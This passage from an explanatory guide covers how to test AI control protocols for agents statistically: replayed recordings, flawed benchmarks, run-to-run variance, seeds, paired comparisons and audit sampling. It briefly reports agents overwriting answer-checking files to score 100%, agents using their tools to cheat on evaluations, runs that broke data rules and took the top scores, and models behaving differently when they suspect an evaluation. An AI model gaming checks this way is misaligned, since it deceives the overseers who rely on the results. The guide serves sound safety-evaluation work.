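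Some changes make the old recordings nearly useless. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the agent's model, the new model reproduced none of 99 recorded attempts, while the old one reproduced all of them. In another test, telling the agent about the gate made it abandon more tasks than predicted from the recordings. A company that updates its model or announces its audit rate should therefore expect to make new recordings.

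A company could use replay to eliminate most of its candidate protocols, reruns to compare the best few, and live runs in a sandbox to check the one it intends to use. The live runs should involve real reviewers with their normal workload, since a recorded decision can't show how someone would judge a new proposal. Results also vary between live runs, so one isn't enough.

### What can make the result wrong

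**Unrealistic cases.** An ordinary agent rarely proposes anything harmful, so testers have to write harmful proposals or instruct a model to make them. If the harmless cases come from real work and the harmful ones from a testing team, the scoring program may learn to recognise the team's style, much as Canale's malware detector partly learned to recognise programming tools. Testers can guard against this by having the same team write some harmless cases and checking that these score no higher than the harmless cases from real work.

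The starting conditions can matter as much as the proposals. Zhao and colleagues tested two agents in a relay, in which the second agent took over the first one's workspace. The second agent caused harm in 11.5% of relays. When they tested it alone, the rate was 17.8% from a clean workspace and about 11.8% from a saved copy of the handover. The clean workspace made the agent look more dangerous in this case, but an artificial start could also make an agent look safer than it is. Both agents caused harm in the same relay four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, so a company that tested each agent separately could badly underestimate how often they fail together.

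The test itself can be flawed. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent tests. In seven, an agent could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it, and in seven the scoring could be wrong about whether the agent had succeeded. One test left its answer-checking files where an agent could overwrite them and score 100% without solving anything. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also warn that agents can use their tools to cheat on evaluations. In a control evaluation, the harm labels, suspicion scores and threshold should be stored where the agent can't read or change them.

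Zhu and colleagues recommend that the program that checks for harm examine parts of the system that the task had no reason to affect, as well as those it should have changed. If the program looks only at the file the agent was supposed to edit, it will record a run as a success even when the agent also leaked the customer database. When a language model does the checking, people should label a representative sample of the same cases to see how often the model is right.

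Models may behave differently when they see signs of an evaluation, and the International Network cautions that a model can suspect it is being evaluated without saying so.

**Disputed labels.** Reviewers and the people who label test cases can disagree about what counts as harmful. Suppose a test has 200 cases labelled harmful, and a second labeller disputes 30 of them. If the protocol selects 102 of the 170 agreed cases and 3 of the disputed ones, its selection rate is 60% without the disputed cases and 52.5% with them. Reporting both figures is more informative than settling the disputes by majority vote, because the difference shows how much the result depends on the labels. If one protocol is better whether or not the disputed cases are included, the company can choose it without resolving the disagreement. If the ranking changes, the company first has to decide which of the disputed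 actions it wants to prevent.

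## How many runs and seeds does a test need?

Suppose a company tests two protocols once each on the same 500 tasks. The agent carries out harmful actions in 20% of the tasks under the first protocol and 18% under the second. The second protocol may be better, or the agent may have happened to propose fewer harmful actions in that test. To tell which, the company needs to know how much the result would change if it repeated the test, which depends on what varies between tests.

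### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | Example | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Another 500 tasks might include more database work | Use more tasks |
| Model sampling | The agent words a command differently and then takes another route | Run each task several times |
| Tools and servers | A slow server makes a command time out | Run both protocols on the same machines over the same days |
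| Training seed | A retrained scoring program ranks proposals differently | Test several trained copies |
| Reviewers | One reviewer recognises more harm than another | Spread the cases over several reviewers |
| Random choice of audits | The draw misses the only harmful proposal | Calculate the average over all possible draws |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of test questions and noise in a model's answers to the same question. The two variances add up to the total. Rerunning the same questions reveals only the second kind. For example, suppose two models each give fixed answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Their scores would never change on a rerun, but a different 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better.

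Tools and servers also add noise. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line agents, has recalibrated limits on time, processing power and memory, which reduced timeouts and errors and so made its measurements less noisy. Buchanan, Linderman and Re write in *Benchmarks as Software* that test environments also change as the outside software they depend on changes.

Training seeds matter when the company plans to retrain its agent or scoring program, because a test of one trained copy applies only to that copy. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with three seeds for most setups but reported only the average, so readers can't judge how much the results varied between seeds.

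Reviewers are harder to rerun than models because, as Wang points out, people cannot completely forget what they thought the first time. A reviewer who sees five runs of one task comes fresh only to the first, so the company should give the runs to different people where it can.

### Why a fixed seed does not make runs identical

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *temperature* setting controls how randomly it picks each one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so two runs should in theory be identical.

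Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the runs then diverge. A seed fixes the random draws, but not the rounding or the behavior of outside servers.

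*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 in which an agent had to fix the same fault in a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then, in one run, the agent searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and fixed the fault. For one agent tested in the paper, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. The scores of whole runs varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the normal temperature.

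Lowering the temperature also changes the agent the company is testing. The same agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal setting and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this may only shift the variation from repeated answers to differences between questions. For example, a model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time can start always getting the first right and the second wrong. Reruns can't average out those differences between questions.

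The company should therefore test at the settings it will use in practice. Seeds are still useful for what they do control, such as the order of tasks and the choice of audits.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two agent programs at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 software faults, which produced 60,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's attempt at a task). The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation (SD) between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A 2-point lead like the one in the opening example could easily come from chance.

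*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the researchers scored the result by its AUC on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The six average AUCs spanned 0.0095, less than the typical SD of 0.0107 between identical runs. When they compared two agents on the same model using the average of three runs each, the worse agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would take about 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another.

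Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a file that was only for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the gaps between averages. A company that judges agents by their best run could therefore choose one because it cheated. The company should check every run for forbidden actions before comparing how much useful work the agents did.

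Some agents are much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop tasks with five seeds. It scored 90.8% on average with an SD of 1.8 points, and 48 of the 50 tasks received the same score every time. That SD matches the largest one in the 60,000 trajectories, but a test with only 50 tasks should vary more, because each task is worth 2 points. If individual tasks had varied as much as they typically did in the larger study, the SD would have been about 1.5 × √10 ≈ 4.7 points. Most of the desktop tasks were either clearly within the model's ability or clearly beyond it. A company needs a small pilot to measure its own SD, because it can't take the figure from someone else's test.

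### How many runs detect a difference

Suppose the company runs each protocol n times and compares the averages. Let s be the standard deviation between identical runs and d the smallest difference that would change its decision. The company wants at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d.

1. The average of n runs has variance s² ÷ n. The difference between two such averages has variance 2s² ÷ n, so its standard error is s√(2 ÷ n).
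2. To keep false alarms to 5%, the company counts a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. To exceed that limit 80% of the time, the real difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. So d = 2.80 × s√(2 ÷ n).
4. Solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.80² × s² ÷ d², which is approximately 16s² ÷ d².

With an SD of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 16 × 2.25 ÷ 4 = 9 runs of each protocol. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With 500 tasks and two protocols, 36 runs of each would take 36,000 task attempts. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when the number is small, so adding a run is sensible when the answer is below about ten.

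The company should fix d, its budgets and its harm scale in advance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that they picked their widest gaps after seeing the data, which makes the numbers of runs needed look too small.

### Why more seeds cannot replace more tasks

The nine runs in this calculation all use the same 500 tasks, so they can show that one protocol is better on those tasks, but not that it would be better on different tasks.

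If a test has n tasks and runs each one T times, the variance of its average score is

(variance between tasks) ÷ n + (variance within tasks) ÷ (n × T).

Running more seeds per task reduces only the error from variance within tasks, while adding tasks also reduces the error from variance between them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

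An example from Miller shows where reruns stop helping. With 198 questions and one answer to each, a comparison of two models can reliably detect differences of 13.2 points or more. Ten answers per question lower that threshold to 7.5 points, and by the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

Reruns are more useful for comparing two protocols than for measuring one. Tasks that are hard under one protocol tend to be hard under the other, which cancels out much of the variation between tasks. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. When it does, averaging several answers to each question makes the comparison much more sensitive.

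### How to pair the runs

To get this benefit, the company has to compare results task by task. Suppose it tries two protocols on the same 200 tasks, and harmful actions run in 40 tasks (20%) under the first and 28 (14%) under the second. If the company treats these as separate samples, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 3.7 points, so it could well be chance.

Now suppose that harm occurred in 26 of the tasks under both protocols, in 14 only under the first, and in 2 only under the second. The standard error of the paired difference is 1.95 points, about a third of the 6-point difference. If the protocols were equally good, the 16 tasks with different results should split roughly evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 14 to 2, in either direction, would happen about 4 times in 1,000.

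Paired runs should use the same starting files, the same tasks and, where the rules allow, the same random audit draws. The company should alternate the protocols instead of testing them in separate weeks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested a larger model a day after a smaller one and could not rule out that a change at the hosting company had contributed to the difference in results, though they thought it unlikely.

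Giving both runs the same model seed helps much less, because the runs diverge once the protocols treat a proposal differently, if not sooner, and their later random choices no longer correspond.

### What zero observed failures mean

Suppose the agent leaks no data in 300 independent runs, each on a different task. Its true leak rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is therefore about 1%. In general, the bound after n runs without a leak is roughly 3 ÷ n.

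The 300 runs might instead be 30 tasks with 10 seeds each. If a task gives the agent no opportunity to leak data, ten clean runs of it reveal little more than one. The *within-task correlation* measures this overlap as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 when runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 when runs of the same task always agree. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 in tests of general assistants that use tools.

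If each task is run m times and runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. Dividing the total number of runs by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With 10 seeds per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs and the bound rises to about 5.5%.

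| Tasks | Seeds per task | Independent runs they are worth | Upper bound after no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 3 | 150 | 2% |
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 19 | 15.5% |

At this correlation, 30 tasks can give no more information than 60 independent runs, however many seeds the company adds. Reruns add even less when the agent is very consistent. In the five-seed test by Aggarwal and colleagues, the correlation for fully completed tasks works out to about 0.93, so the 250 runs give only as much information as about 53 independent runs.

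This adjustment is approximate. A test with no leaks can't show how leaks cluster, so the company has to estimate the correlation from milder kinds of harm or from an earlier test. The factor of 5.5 is also derived for averages, not for counts of zero. Suppose that some tasks are dangerous and that the agent leaks data in half of its runs on those, which makes the correlation close to 0.5. Ten seeds would almost certainly expose a dangerous task, so 30 clean tasks imply that fewer than 9.5% of tasks are dangerous and that the overall leak rate is below about 4.8%. If the risk varies more smoothly between tasks, the bound can be as low as 3.4% for the same correlation. The 5.5% bound is therefore rough and fairly cautious. It also applies only if the agent behaves in real use as it did in the test, which a hostile agent might not.

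Treating repeated runs of a task as independent also makes the standard error too small, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, adjusts for them. The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task and calculate the standard error from those averages. If some tasks are related, such as several that involve the same database, the company should treat the whole group as one unit. Miller found that this adjustment made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

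Mixing different kinds of task can also distort the correlation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) subtracts each task's average before pooling results, because differences between the averages would otherwise inflate the estimate. A company that pools file deletions with data leaks should similarly correct for the average of each kind.

### Averaging over random audits

When a protocol chooses its reviews at random, the company knows the probability of every possible choice, so it can calculate the average result without rerunning the agent for each one.

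Take the earlier example in which staff review 10 of 40 outgoing proposals at random and catch 12.5% of the harmful ones. If 4 of the 40 are harmful, staff catch 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 of them on average. The chance that the draw misses all four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

A simulation with 20 random draws would estimate this 30% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The exact calculation has no sampling error, so the company can use its seeds for the parts of the test that it can't calculate. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied the same approach to their recorded runs to calculate what a team would gain by making several attempts and keeping the best.

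The company should report the 30% as well as the average. On a real day it makes only one draw, and a protocol with a good average may still have many days on which reviewers see nothing harmful.

The calculation is harder if a catch changes what happens next. It is still manageable under a simple rule, such as ending the agent's access at the first catch. If each of the four harmful proposals has an independent 12.5% chance of being caught, the first runs with probability 0.875, the second with probability 0.875², and so on, so the average number that run is 0.875 + 0.875² + 0.875³ + 0.875⁴ ≈ 2.9. If the agent may try something else after a refusal, the company needs to rerun it from the saved state and weight each outcome by the probability of the draw that led to it.

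### Why the worst seed gets worse

A cautious company may want to report its worst run as well as its average. But the worst of many runs is usually worse than the worst of a few, so a team that tests more thoroughly will usually look worse by this measure, even with the same protocol. If the catch rate averages 30% with an SD of 4 points between runs, and follows a bell curve, the worst run will be about 27% on average with 3 runs, 24% with 10 and 20% with 100.

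The gap between the best and worst runs also tends to grow with the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs, and would probably have found wider ones across 100.

Counting a task as unsafe if any seed causes harm creates a similar problem. If the agent causes harm in 5% of its runs on a task, there is a 40% chance that at least one of 10 seeds will show harm, and a 92% chance with 50 seeds. On useful work, one agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five attempts.

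The company should therefore state the number of seeds next to any worst result. For comparisons, a better measure is one that doesn't depend on that number, such as the catch rate that 90% of runs exceed or the chance of harm over a fixed amount of real use. For example, if the agent will perform a task 20 times a month, managers can use the chance of at least one harmful action in 20 runs.

### A worked reporting plan

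Suppose the company wants to compare its current protocol with a new one, each with 20 reviews a day. Before the main test, it decides that the new protocol is worth adopting only if it reduces the share of task runs with a harmful action by at least 5 percentage points.

In a small pilot, harm occurs in about 20% of runs, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, with 0.08 between tasks and 0.08 within them. A task's risks under the two protocols also appear to have a correlation of 0.8, so the between-task variance of the difference in risk between protocols is 2 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.032.

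**Size of the test.** With K runs of each task under each protocol, Miller's formula gives the number of tasks as

7.85 × (0.032 + 0.16 ÷ K) ÷ 0.05².

The 7.85 is the square of the 2.80 standard errors from before.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Runs per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 603 | 603 |
| 2 | 352 | 704 |
| 5 | 201 | 1,005 |
| 10 | 151 | 1,510 |

The company has only 200 suitable tasks, so it runs each one five times under each protocol. Running 603 different tasks once each would take the fewest runs. At 100 runs a day, each protocol takes ten simulated days. Each day uses 20 reviews of 15 minutes, so the two protocols together take 100 hours of reviewers' time.

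The company alternates the protocols, and each reviewer works under both. Tasks on the same day share 20 reviews, so the company shuffles which tasks fall on the same day. It decides in advance how to count timeouts and records every one.

**Checking the analysis.** *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference is noise. The company can do the same with two sets of runs under its current protocol. If such comparisons show a clear difference much more than 5% of the time, its error bars are too narrow.

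A test also has to allow for the number of comparisons it makes. Comparing protocols on five kinds of harm at four budgets takes 20 comparisons, and on average one of them would appear significant at the 5% level by chance even if the protocols were identical. *evalci* corrects for every comparison made, not just those reported.

**Reporting it.** With invented results, the report could read as follows:

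- **Size:** 200 tasks, five runs of each under both protocols, with the dates and the version of every component.
- **Harm:** 20% of runs under the current protocol and 14% under the new one. The difference is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 9.5, calculated from the differences for each task.
- **Individual seeds:** 11.5%, 13%, 14%, 15% and 16.5% of tasks with harm under the new protocol.
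- **Data leaks:** none in 1,000 runs under the new protocol. At a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about 333 independent runs, so the upper bound is roughly 0.9%. Treating all 1,000 as independent would have given 0.3%.
- **Random audits:** the average over all possible draws, and the chance that a day's draw contains nothing harmful.
- **Useful work:** the share of tasks finished under each protocol, with an interval calculated in the same way.
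- **Problem runs:** how many timed out or broke the rules of the test, and the main results with and without them.

The interval for harm excludes zero but includes differences smaller than 5 points. The new protocol is therefore probably better, but the company can't yet be confident that the improvement is large enough to justify adopting it. Rerunning the same 200 tasks would narrow the interval only a little, so the next step would be to write more tasks.
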